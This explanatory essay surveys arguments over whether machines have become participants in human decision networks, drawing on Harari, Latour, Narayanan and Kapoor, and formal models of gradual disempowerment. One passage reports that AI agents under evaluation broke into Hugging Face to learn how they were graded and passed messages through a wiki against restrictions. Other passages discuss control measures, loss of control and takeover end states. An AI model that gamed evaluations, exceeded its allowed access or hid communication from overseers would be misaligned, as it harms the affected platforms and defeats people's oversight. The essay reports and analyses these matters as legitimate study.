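# From human-only to mixed human-machine networks of information and decision-making

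## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A decision network is a set of actors who pass information to one another and make choices that bind or affect one another. Village councils, banks, armies and stock exchanges are all examples. For most of history, people did all the interpreting and choosing in these networks, even when they used devices such as tablets, ledgers, presses, telegraphs and adding machines. A growing body of work in history, computer science and the social sciences claims that computers now fill roles in these networks that only people used to fill.

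The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the claim its best-known form in *Nexus* (2024). Harari argues that large societies relied on two kinds of chain. Person-to-person chains could hold together a band of a few dozen, while person-to-story chains let strangers cooperate because they knew the same scripture or trusted the same currency. Writing and printing helped stories spread but added no new kind of member to the network. Institutions as different as the Roman Empire, the Catholic Church and the Soviet Union all relied on human brains to process information and make decisions. AI, Harari writes, is the "first technology in history that can make decisions and create new ideas by itself".

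That sentence refers to two abilities, selecting and composing. A clay tablet can record a debt but cannot decide whether to forgive it. Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible, as Harari notes in the short essay *Artificial Intelligence*, but could not write a new commentary on it. Computers can both select and compose, and they can pass the result to other computers with no person in between. For example, a lender's program can request a record from a credit bureau's program and use it to price a loan before anyone at either firm has seen the record or the price.

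Harari's slogan that AI is an agent and not a tool covers more than one idea. *Nexus* counts as agents the computers that already decide who gets a mortgage or a job. But in an interview with the editor Nathan Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari adds that a system is not AI if people can anticipate its every action. Many lending programs are scorecards that add points for income, subtract points for missed payments, and compare the total with a cut-off. Anyone who has the scorecard can predict the result. A computer running one is therefore already deciding about mortgages by the book's standard, but it is not AI by the interview's definition.

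The claim is easier to test with unpredictability left out. In this report, a participant is therefore an actor whose own choice among options changes what happens next. A machine qualifies only if no person makes that choice case by case. A tool is a device that stores, carries or calculates while a person makes each choice. A mixed network is a decision network with both human and machine participants. Writers use "bot" and "AI agent" loosely. Here, a bot is any program, however simple, that acts on a network without a person directing each action. An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal by someone, then chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach it. This is much narrower than Harari's "agent", which includes the social media algorithms of the 2010s.

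### Two earlier academic versions

*Understanding Human-Machine Networks* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2015) addressed a similar subject about nine years before *Nexus*. It surveys work on groups of people and machines that together produce more than their members could separately. It identifies eight types, including search engines, online markets, social media, crowdsourcing and mass collaborations such as Wikipedia. The machines must "transform and/or influence, not just transmit", so telephone, telegraph, e-mail and television networks fall largely outside the survey. In the networks that qualify, the machines' influence varies. A program may simply list what people contribute, filter and rank the contributions as a search engine does, or alter them.

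This is close to the idea of a mixed network, but wider. In public-resource computing, another of the eight types, volunteers lend spare computer capacity to a large calculation. A volunteer's machine transforms its input thoroughly but makes no choices that matter to anyone, so it is a tool in the sense used here. The survey also makes two simplifications that make Harari's claim harder to test. Tsvetkova and colleagues count an organisation as one human actor if it behaves like a single person, and they draw a group of connected machines as one node when everyone in the network perceives it as one unit. These simplifications are sensible in such a broad survey, but treating a bank as one human actor hides who inside it turned down a loan.

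Three of the same researchers then took up the word "agency". Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016), in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications*, set out why the older literature disagrees about it. One sociological tradition defines agency as the capability to make a difference, and a machine can plainly have that. A psychological tradition reserves the word for acts done intentionally, and on that definition machines have none. Engen and colleagues accept that machines lack intentions of their own, and propose that they nonetheless have agency to the degree that they do four things:

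- perform activities of a personal and creative nature
- influence other actors in the network
- let people act through them, as one acts through a proxy
- strike people as having agency

The last item is a poor guide to who decides. A household assistant with a pleasant voice would do well on it without choosing anything important, while a credit score the applicant never sees would do badly. The second item is closest to what a test needs. The paper's cases illustrate the definition but do not test it. One is an evacuation system under development, one is a small set of interviews about monitoring arthritis, and one is a future smart home that Engen and colleagues ask the reader to imagine.

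### One loan, five roles

Suppose a baker asks a bank for £20,000 to replace an oven. The bank has a loan officer and a computer, and the computer might have any of five roles.

A computer in a network may be a carrier of information, which makes it a tool however fast it is. For example, it may store a loan application, calculate the monthly repayment and display the file to a loan officer, who then decides whether to lend.

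As an adviser, the program does somewhat more. It compares the baker's record with those of past borrowers and displays a score of 540 and a recommendation to refuse the loan. Nothing happens until the officer decides. As long as the officer really makes the decision, the program is still a tool, though it may sway the officer.

Now suppose the bank gets 300 applications a week and the officer has time for 40. A program picks the 40, and the baker's is not among them. The program is now a filter of options, and it has agenda control, meaning power over which options reach the people who choose. It is also a participant, since nobody at the bank decided to leave out this file. The officer did not refuse the baker, because the officer never saw the application. Filters are easy to overlook because every decision in the bank's records still has a person's name beside it.

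In the fourth role, the program is a decider subject to human review. It issues a refusal, which stands unless the officer changes it. The score and the screen could be the same ones the adviser used, but the result differs if the officer does nothing. Human review is a step at which a person can accept, change or reject a machine's output. Its timing matters because an officer who looks before the letter goes out has the chance to judge the case, but if the officer looks only when the baker complains, the refusal was already an automated decision, meaning one that takes effect without a person judging that case.

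Last, the program may make the decision itself. If it refuses an application, the letter goes out and no one at the bank will look at the file. If it approves, the money arrives in minutes.

A single bank can use a program in several of these roles. The program might decide on loans under £5,000, advise on larger ones and only carry the paperwork for the largest, so you learn very little by asking whether the bank "uses AI in lending". People are involved even when the program decides, because somebody chose the cut-off. The definition of a participant includes the words "case by case" to allow for this, since the credit committee set a rule but did not choose the individual borrowers. Some critics hold that whoever sets the rule is the only decider and that the machine remains a tool throughout.

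### The officer signs, the score settles it

Job descriptions are an unreliable guide to a machine's actual role. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. A manager can have formal authority while a better-informed subordinate has real authority. If the manager has not studied the options, and their interests are close enough to the subordinate's, approving the subordinate's proposal is better than picking blindly, so the manager has little reason to use the right to refuse.

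A score can take the subordinate's place. Under the bank's rules, only the officer can refuse a loan, and the officer's signature is on the baker's letter. But the officer has four minutes per file, cannot see how the program arrived at 540, and would have to justify lending against it in writing, so the officer signs the refusal. Had the score been 640, the officer would have signed an approval. The officer therefore has formal authority, but the score has real authority, even though the bank's own documents call the system advisory. The system has become a participant rather than an adviser because the officer no longer makes the selection.

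An outsider can test whether the officer or the score has the real authority by changing the score and leaving the rest of the file alone. If the officer's decision changes with the score, the score has the real authority. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show this, because an officer who agrees with the score on 98 files in 100 may be deferring to it or may be reading the same facts and reaching the same sound conclusion.

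*An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Digital Watch's record of a talk Harari gave at Davos, describes the reverse of the loan case. A corporation, a river in New Zealand or a Hindu god in India can be a legal person with rights, such as the right to sue. But human trustees decide whether the god sues, so people hold the real authority while the formal authority belongs to something that cannot choose. Harari worries that an AI system with legal personhood could hold both kinds of authority.

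The distinction between formal and real authority also clarifies a dispute that Harari and Gardels discuss, over Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Everyone Harari had spoken to agreed that AI had become central to choosing targets and that people did the shooting, but they disagreed about who was giving the orders. Some said that people approved the program's selections with very little checking, and others said that analysts reviewed all the relevant data before any strike. Harari did not know which account to believe, and thought that practice had probably varied over the war. These reports are second-hand and prove nothing about what happened. People hold formal authority in both accounts, so the dispute is about real authority. Settling it would require evidence about the checking itself, such as the minutes spent on each target and the share of targets that analysts rejected.

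The question is harder with more than two actors. Formal models then identify decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement settles a choice whatever the others want.

### Three statements inside the claim

Harari's claim combines three statements: machines take part in decision networks, their part is growing, and their presence changes outcomes. Any of these could be false while another is true.

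None of the three statements requires a machine to be conscious. In the Davos talk that Digital Watch transcribes, Harari finds "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything" but also describes them as making decisions. Tsvetkova and colleagues likewise write that machines have no motivation, yet count them as significant contributors. The baker gets the same refusal, with the same effect on the bakery, whether or not the machine is conscious. The question of machine consciousness may still matter a great deal for other reasons.

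The first statement, that machines take part, is a claim of existence, so one well-documented case is enough to establish it. That case can come from a case history or a field study of a network that people and machines share. Laws and court rulings also help, since litigation tends to reveal how an institution reached a decision. Where a person stands between the machine and the result, studies of reviewers are needed to show whether that person does any selecting. Even a scorecard with a cut-off is enough to make the first statement true, so it can be true without anything very remarkable having happened.

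Measuring growth requires counts that use the same definition every year, but it is easy to count the wrong thing. Tsvetkova and colleagues found 708 publications on social media in 2008 and 8,991 in 2014, but the increase was in scholars' attention rather than in machine activity. Counts of bots have a similar weakness, since a bot that posts the temperature every hour adds to the traffic without making decisions for anyone. Surveys of whether firms have adopted AI combine all five roles unless they also cover what the system may do without a person.

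The third statement is causal, so testing it requires a comparison. Machines can change outcomes enormously without selecting anything, as the printing press did, so a machine that selects information should be compared with either a machine that only carries it or a person in the same role. Experiments can make this comparison by giving some groups a machine member and others none, though they use artificial tasks and cover short periods. Field studies have real stakes but seldom have a clean comparison group. Formal models show what would follow if a network obeyed certain rules, but they cannot show that any actual network does.

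The first and third statements can each be true without the other. If the bank trained its program on the officer's old decisions and the program reproduced them perfectly, a machine would be deciding, but every applicant would get the same answer the officer would have given. If an officer weighs the score honestly and lets it influence only the doubtful cases, the officer is still deciding, but some of those applicants will get a different answer because of the score.

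## Arguments over whether machines are participants or tools

When a lending program rejects a baker's loan application and nobody at the bank sees it, the program is a participant under the definition used here. Harari would agree. Other writers would say that objects have always taken part in decisions, that the program is a summary of human knowledge with no aims of its own, or that it remains a tool as long as the bank can limit it and switch it off. Some of these writers disagree about what happens at the bank, and others only about whether to call the program a participant.

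### Machines as new members of the network

Harari's main argument is that AI makes choices that earlier inventions left to people. The owner of an atom bomb decides which city to destroy, but Harari says in a conversation with Gardels that AI will eventually choose even which new AIs to develop.

Harari's best example is social media. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube gave their ranking algorithms the goal of increasing engagement, the time people spend on the site. Harari argues that the algorithms learned that hatred, fear and greed hold people's attention, so they spread posts that provoked those emotions. Nobody at the companies had asked for that. If he is right, the algorithms, unlike a printing press, chose how to pursue the goal people had given them.

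Harari argues that a program that can only rank posts or score loans can still matter, because it has the power of an institution such as a bank behind it. He compares it to a brilliant tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but is very powerful inside the American legal system. Because programs work inside institutions, he has little faith in companies' promises to shut down faulty ones. A company can shut down a single system, but if programs inside a country's hospitals, schools and armed forces start to go wrong, the country can't shut down all those institutions.

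Reviewers of *Nexus* mostly accept Harari's examples but question the conclusions he draws from them. The Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) finds the historical perspective fresh but says Harari sometimes cherry-picks and leaves out technical progress in understanding AI and new proposals for guardrails. In cases such as Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used an algorithm to look for welfare cheats, the review blames the politicians who delegated their judgement as well as the people who wrote the code.

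The charge of cherry-picking weakens Harari's forecasts more than the claim that machines take part, because that claim needs only one good case. The omission of guardrails also matters, because Harari's pessimism about shutting machines down assumes that no lesser measure would work. But blaming politicians doesn't show that the machine was only a tool. A callous official still makes decisions, even though the minister who appointed the official shares the blame for them.

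In 2018 Harari argued that AI could strengthen dictatorships. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that anyone knows this. They cite an argument that authoritarian states suppress the behaviour from which a program could learn to predict unrest. They add that junior officials can doctor the documents a program summarises for their superiors, as they already doctor statistics. But by 2024 Harari was calling the idea only a "prominent hypothesis" and warning dictators that AI might become a subordinate they couldn't control, so the two sides are closer than the criticism suggests.

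### Latour and the speed bump

Harari's history begins with networks in which people did all the interpreting and choosing. The French sociologist Bruno Latour doubted that such a network had ever existed. He helped found actor-network theory, which traces every person or object that affects the outcome of a situation. In the essay *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, he compares sociologists to cosmologists searching for the universe's missing mass. The ties and moral rules between people seem too weak to hold a society together, and Latour argues that this is because sociologists have left out the objects.

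Latour's speed bump shows how an object can do social work. If a university wants cars to slow down on its campus, it could post a police officer, put up a sign, or have engineers lay a ridge of concrete across the road. As a FutureLearn lesson on Latour explains, engineers who build the bump have "inscribed" a programme of action in the concrete and delegated the officer's job to it. The bump also changes why drivers slow down. With a sign, they slow down to avoid endangering people, but with a bump they do it to protect their suspension, so it works even on drivers who don't care about the students. Through the bump, the engineers can still affect how people drive years after leaving.

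Latour gives a subtler example, a car that flashes a light and sounds an alarm until the driver buckles up. He then imagines an engineer who connects the ignition to a sensor in the belt, so that the engine won't start until the belt is fastened. A policeman would see the same law-abiding driver whether the cause was good habits or the sensor, and Latour asks where the morality is in each case. One could say something similar of the ledgers in Harari's history. Although a ledger makes no decisions, one with a column for debts and none for hardship influences what a lender does.

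The usual reply is that a speed bump is not a participant because it does not choose among options. It is the same for an ambulance and a speeding student, because the engineers made the only choice, once, for everybody. By this reasoning, a bump with a sensor that rose only for cars going above 30 km/h would be a participant, because it would treat two drivers differently with no person choosing between them.

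This reply works for the speed bump but not for the ignition lock, which starts one driver's car and not another's. That selection is about as simple as possible, but no person makes it. Lotteries are an older example. People have long drawn lots to pick jurors, so no person chooses them, although a lottery takes no account of who the candidates are. Latour is therefore partly right even on the narrower test, since people never made quite every selection. A defensible version of Harari's history would be that machines' selections were few and crude until computers arrived.

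Latour (2002) reports that sociologists, philosophers and moralists accused him of confusing the moral reasoning people owe one another with the way objects function. A teacher writing in CASTAC's *Speed-Bump, Meet Knee Defender* worries that students will dismiss simple examples like the speed bump as obvious. Most people would accept that speed bumps slow cars down, but they might well deny that this makes a speed bump the same sort of thing as a police officer, and the example does little to persuade them.

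Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, describes actor-network theory as more a method than a theory of society. The method is useful because it reminds investigators to consider the form, the screen and the four-minute limit when asking why a loan officer signed. But if everything that makes a difference is an actor, a lending program is only one of very many actors, and the method gives no reason to expect that introducing one will change anything.

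### Large models as cultural and social technologies

Latour treated as actors things that other people saw only as objects. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue by contrast that people wrongly see large AI models as agents. These models, which include the language models behind chatbots, learn statistical patterns from enormous quantities of human text and images. Farrell and colleagues argue that such a model is best understood as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during its development.

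Farrell and colleagues' comparison of large models with markets goes further than their comparison with libraries. A baker buying flour doesn't need to know about the harvest, the price of diesel or the miller's wages, because the price of flour sums them up. An election result sums up opinions in a similar way, and a bureaucratic category sums up people. These summaries are useful because they leave most things out, but they can do harm for the same reason. Farrell and colleagues cite central banks, which watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market before the 2008 crisis. Large models are also summaries, though people can rearrange them in new ways. They tend to be least accurate about whatever was rare in the training data.

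Farrell and colleagues think so many people take models for agents out of an old habit. People find large systems hard to think about, so they tell stories about characters. They talk about what "the market" wants, and the law treats companies as persons. In their view, the chatbot is another such character, like Hercules or Peter Rabbit.

In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi focus more on who gains and who loses from each summary. In nineteenth-century Chicago, a national grain market needed standard grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. Owners of grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed, but had trouble explaining how they were being robbed through a system that looked technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar fights over the categories inside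 AI systems, which will be even harder to describe.

The theory doesn't play AI down, though it is often read that way, and it doesn't make models tools in the sense used here. Nobody in a large grain market sets the price, yet the price determines who can afford bread, so a system can have no goals and still determine what happens to people. Farrell and Shalizi also quote a comparison of human officials with programs that decide individual cases. An official who meets an odd case may rethink what the policy means, while the program applies the boundary it already has. Such a program makes selections, so it can be a participant without being an agent in Farrell's sense. The market analogy tends to hide one difference, which is that a market works through the choices of buyers and sellers, while a lending program can refuse a baker a loan without anyone making a choice that day.

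The theory is harder to apply to systems that pursue a goal over many steps. Farrell and colleagues describe an agent as something that can perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it and revise them as evidence comes in, and design new goals. In March 2025 they saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, but they thought that all existing systems were very far from it and that making large models larger would not help.

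In an AI agent built on a large model, the model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, that year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Agents also passed messages to one another through an old wiki, despite restrictions on doing so.

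These agents acted on a changing world and adjusted to what they found. It is less clear whether they designed new goals. The evaluation gave them tasks to do well at, but nobody told them to break into another company. The case therefore looks like Harari's account of social media, in which people supplied the goal but not the means. Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models are no more agents than library card catalogues were. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but it doesn't fit a model running in a loop like this one.

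Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 version is easier to defend. They call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making", and an agent that breaks into a company during somebody else's evaluation may still have no motives of its own. They can also correctly point out that the agents' skills came from human writing. But this doesn't settle who makes the selection, since a loan officer also learned the job from other people and still makes decisions.

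### Algorithms that make the rules and also play

If large models resemble institutions, an AI agent resembles an institution that acts on its own account. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça have argued for some years that algorithms are institutions because they supply rules that structure how people deal with one another, shape how people make sense of things, and influence who gets what. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026), they say they now think AI agents strain this framework, because an agent can be both an institution and an actor at the same time.

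In an online marketplace, the program that ranks products is an institution in their sense, since every seller has to compete on its terms. A seller's AI agent that adjusts prices through the day is an actor working within those terms. The marketplace might also offer shoppers an agent that picks a product and pays for it. If the same system does the ranking and the buying, it both sets the terms of competition and spends customers' money under them.

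Agents work too fast for people to supervise each step, so the usual proposal is to add more algorithms, such as automated systems of identity, registration and licensing. This proposal is what most worries Almeida and colleagues, because each added layer leaves people with less to do. They would rather have people define and record each agent's objectives, so that responsibility remains traceable, and have people lead the audits.

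They don't work through a case of one system in both roles, so for now the argument is conceptual. The problem also has precedents. Legislators vote on their own pay, and brokers have sometimes owned the stock exchanges they trade on. Institutions usually deal with such conflicts by separating the roles, and a regulator could try the same with the marketplace by requiring one system for ranking and another for buying. Its success would depend on whether the two systems operate independently.

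### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. "Normal" is a misleading word, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They use the phrase "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

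Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They say that people who fear superintelligence mostly assume very capable systems will gain power, and so try to give those systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capability from turning into power. Before a new AI method affects society, somebody has to build a product, organisations have to adopt it, and people have to change how they work. This takes time and gives people chances to intervene. Electric power, for example, did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines.

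Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control a system without approving every decision it makes. In their view, requiring approval usually fails because either the reviewer starts approving everything without checking or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. A bank that followed this advice might let its program decide alone, with nobody seeing the baker's file, but halt it automatically if refusals suddenly doubled and audit a sample of decisions every month. The program would be a participant in the sense used here, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still call it a tool.

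There is still a factual dispute over whether the people who set the limits would keep real authority. Narayanan later argues that they would, because someone has to be accountable. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he and Mounk discuss a model of office work as a sandwich, in which people decide what to do, someone or something does it, and people check and deliver the result. Narayanan says AI now writes most code, but this has compressed only the middle layer, and the other two have grown to fill the time saved. Mounk objects that this may describe only firms that developed before AI, and that new firms might design themselves around AI and replace much of the judgement in the outer layers too.

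A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, extends this worry. According to the post, Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. They would keep only formal authority, like the loan officer who signs whatever the score implies. Some researchers call this kind of slow loss of influence gradual disempowerment, and it would not require any AI system to escape human control.

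Narayanan and Kapoor have less to say against Harari's favourite examples. Their 2025 essay excludes military AI. On social media, they accept that market forces were arguably too weak to align companies' revenues with society's benefit and that regulators were slow to act. They attribute this to the difficulty of tracing social harms to a product, and they consider the research on such harms inconclusive. Harari blames the algorithm's choices and they blame the incentives around it, but in both accounts institutions did not control the technology well.

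Narayanan and Kapoor's position has also shifted. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. A breakthrough in capability should therefore not make anyone more sceptical of their view. By July 2026, in the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

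The break-in at Hugging Face then happened during an evaluation, before any deployment. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They still think that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and add that the misbehaviour came to light while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* makes a similar argument. It compares the episode to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that infected a tenth of the machines on the internet and prompted institutions to prepare for worse.

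This defence is stronger evidence that people can control AI than that they will. OpenAI had the expertise and, presumably, the motive to use existing methods. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes even the claim that people can control AI, arguing that control is not enough without alignment, meaning AI whose aims are acceptable to begin with. Unger and Narayanan returned to prescription in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026), arguing that AI can develop in different directions, and that too much research goes into replacing workers and too little into making them more capable.

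### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of the dispute is over the word "agent". Harari uses it for anything that makes decisions, Latour for anything that makes a difference, and Farrell and Shalizi for something with motives of its own. A lending program can be an agent in the first two senses but not the third, and no experiment will show which sense is correct. "Tool" is similarly unclear, since Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to anything people can keep within limits, including programs that decide cases by themselves. "Normal" is even less clear. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI is not normal if it changes what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

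Each position also rests on a factual claim that could be false. Harari would be wrong about banks if changing the score never changed who got a loan. The social media example would fail if company records showed that engineers had knowingly chosen outrage as the way to raise engagement, because the choice would then have been theirs.

Latour's approach is harder to refute because it is a method. But the claim that an object matters in a particular case fails if people behave the same way after someone removes the object. The suggestion that computers add nothing new in kind would be weaker if a device that selects changed a group's decisions in ways that no fixed device could.

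An AI system that kept pursuing a goal nobody had given it, across unrelated tasks and against instructions, would be strong evidence against Farrell and Shalizi's position. The Hugging Face agents don't meet this standard because their conduct was tied to one evaluation. Almeida and colleagues would have overstated the strain on their framework if operators could always change the rules without modifying the agents and the agents' actions never changed the rules for anyone else.

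In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They exclude tests in which a chatbot persuades people to give money to charity, because people often do that willingly. An AI escaping from a company that had properly applied the known methods of control would be a more serious problem for their view.

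The most direct way to test Harari's view against the normal-technology view would be to observe an institution trying to withdraw a system it depends on. The bank might find after five years that its program has been refusing loans to sound businesses, when it no longer employs anyone who can assess a loan. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the bank to limit the program, hire people and recover, at some expense, while Harari would expect the program to stay in use.

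## Formal models of who holds decision power

A bank that relies on a lending program can most easily take back control early, while it still employs people who can assess a loan. But first it has to notice that it is losing control, and each small step may look harmless. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure the loss. Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux a policy researcher, both at the American research organisation RAND.

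Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. In this theory, a coalition is decisive for one option over another if the group picks that option whenever everyone in the coalition prefers it, whatever the other members want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive. They add AI systems to the set of possible members. A machine's "preference" can be the option it selects.

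Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of their members are people. They describe three ways for people to lose power. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in a decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and so join the decisive coalitions. The third is agenda control, which the program had when it picked the 40 loan applications the officer would see.

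### A panel of five

To illustrate the metrics, suppose a panel of five people at the bank decides on large loans by majority vote. Any three who agree get their way, so the minimal decisive coalitions are the 10 possible groups of three. The bank then replaces people with programs, one at a time.

| Machines on the panel | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-machine coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
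| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When a machine takes one of the five seats, the number of winning three-vote coalitions made up only of people falls from 10 to four. With two machines, all three people have to agree to win without a machine's vote. With three machines, people can't win on their own. A bank that tracked only the size of the minimal winning coalitions would miss this change, because it still takes three votes to win.

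Minimal coalitions do get smaller if the bank removes people without giving machines seats. Suppose programs prepare the files so thoroughly that the bank abolishes two of the five seats. The three remaining people form three minimal coalitions of two. Every coalition is still entirely human, but two people can now make decisions that used to require three.

So far, the panel's two machines have voted independently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that a few companies and models will probably dominate at first, so a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. If the panel's two machines run on the same model, they may always vote alike.

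The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts the cases in which a voter could change the result by switching sides, then divides by the total for all voters. If three people and two machines decide by majority vote and the machines always agree, the machines act as one voter with two votes. The three people can vote in eight ways, and the machines' vote settles the result in the six where one or two people vote yes. Each person's vote settles the result in only two cases, when the machines are on one side and the other two people are both on the other. The machines therefore account for six of the 12 cases, which gives them 50% of the power with 40% of the seats.

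The panel's rules have not changed, so a list of coalitions based on them would contain the same 10 groups. Finding the extra power would require checking how the machines actually vote. The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true of real panels. If the three people always agreed, they would have all the power.

### Twenty towns and a shortlist

Suppose the panel is all human again and has to choose one of 20 towns for a new branch. A program cuts the list to two, and the panel votes. All 10 minimal coalitions are still human, even though the program ruled out 18 of the towns.

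How much power this gives the program depends on how it picks the two towns. Suppose a majority of the panel would rank the 20 towns in a consistent order from best to worst. A program that knew the order could get the panel to choose any town except the worst by pairing it with one that the panel likes less, even though everyone on the panel would vote freely and honestly.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways because people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded. Whether the metrics reveal it depends on which options the analyst includes. If a program shortlists two towns and five people choose between them by majority vote, any three people are decisive between those two. But if all five prefer a town the program removed, they can't choose it unless they can ask for the full list. An auditor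 would therefore need a record of what the program removed.

Agenda control is much older than AI. A clerk who drew up the shortlist would have the same power as the program. One difference is that a single model could draw up shortlists for hundreds of banks.

### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state for the loss of human agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Any group that can decide anything must then include the whole coalition, so each coalition member has a veto and no one else's agreement matters.

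This definition doesn't mention machines. An absolute monarch is also a single decisive coalition, and so is a jury that must be unanimous, at least for its verdict. The end state is a loss of human agency only if machines make up the coalition or control it, so an analyst also has to identify its members.

If "all choices" includes the choice of who decides, only the coalition can change the rules. As Boudreaux says, the AIs in control would have to decide to give power back. But people have overthrown absolute monarchs by refusing to obey them, so a formal monopoly on decisions need not last. Boudreaux also expects the end state to be irreversible for practical reasons. People may no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated.

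These predictions about people and institutions need their own evidence. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell argues that people lose skills they stop practising, and that there may then be nobody who can repair a system when it goes wrong. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI changes people's incentives to learn. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of the particular case. A loan officer, for example, needs to know why bakeries fail and whether this baker's street is losing customers. If officers stop learning about either, the bank may no longer be able to overrule its program well, even if it still has the right to.

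Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes a modest precedent, a November 2024 agreement between the US and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

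A minimum requirement that every decisive coalition include a person would allow two machines on the bank's panel but not three. Two machines and one person could still outvote the other two people. If that person always approved what the machines recommended, the panel would meet the requirement, but the machines would in practice make the decisions.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

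The coalition model describes who has power but doesn't explain why people would lose it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests, though imperfectly, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work, thought and cooperation, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it.

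A government funded by taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive. It also can't treat its soldiers and police, or the communities they come from, too badly, because those forces might refuse orders or let someone else overthrow it. Officials who apply the law can use their discretion in hard cases. If AI did most of the work, operated the weapons and interpreted the law, a government would have fewer reasons to care what its citizens wanted.

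Soldiers have no formal vote on whether to fire on protesters, but the order takes effect only if enough of them obey. One could therefore count them as members of the decisive coalition. Autonomous weapons would remove them from that coalition, but counting only people with formal authority would not show this change.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that runs on AI with "rentier" states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian for this reason. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while continuing to tax its citizens. A country with strong institutions might likewise remain democratic as it grows rich from AI, although Norway still needs its people to work and AI might remove that need too.

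Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so people influence the economy both by making things and by buying them. If AI replaced their labour, most people would lose their main source of income and, without extensive redistribution, much of their influence as customers.

Competition alone could cause people to lose decision power. In an example from CBS News, the owner of a hammer factory would like to keep the staff, but a competitor has bought robots that make hammers more cheaply, so the owner has to buy them too or go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues think governments face similar pressure from rival states. They call it relative disempowerment if people become richer while losing influence, and absolute disempowerment if, in the worst case, people struggle to meet even basic needs.

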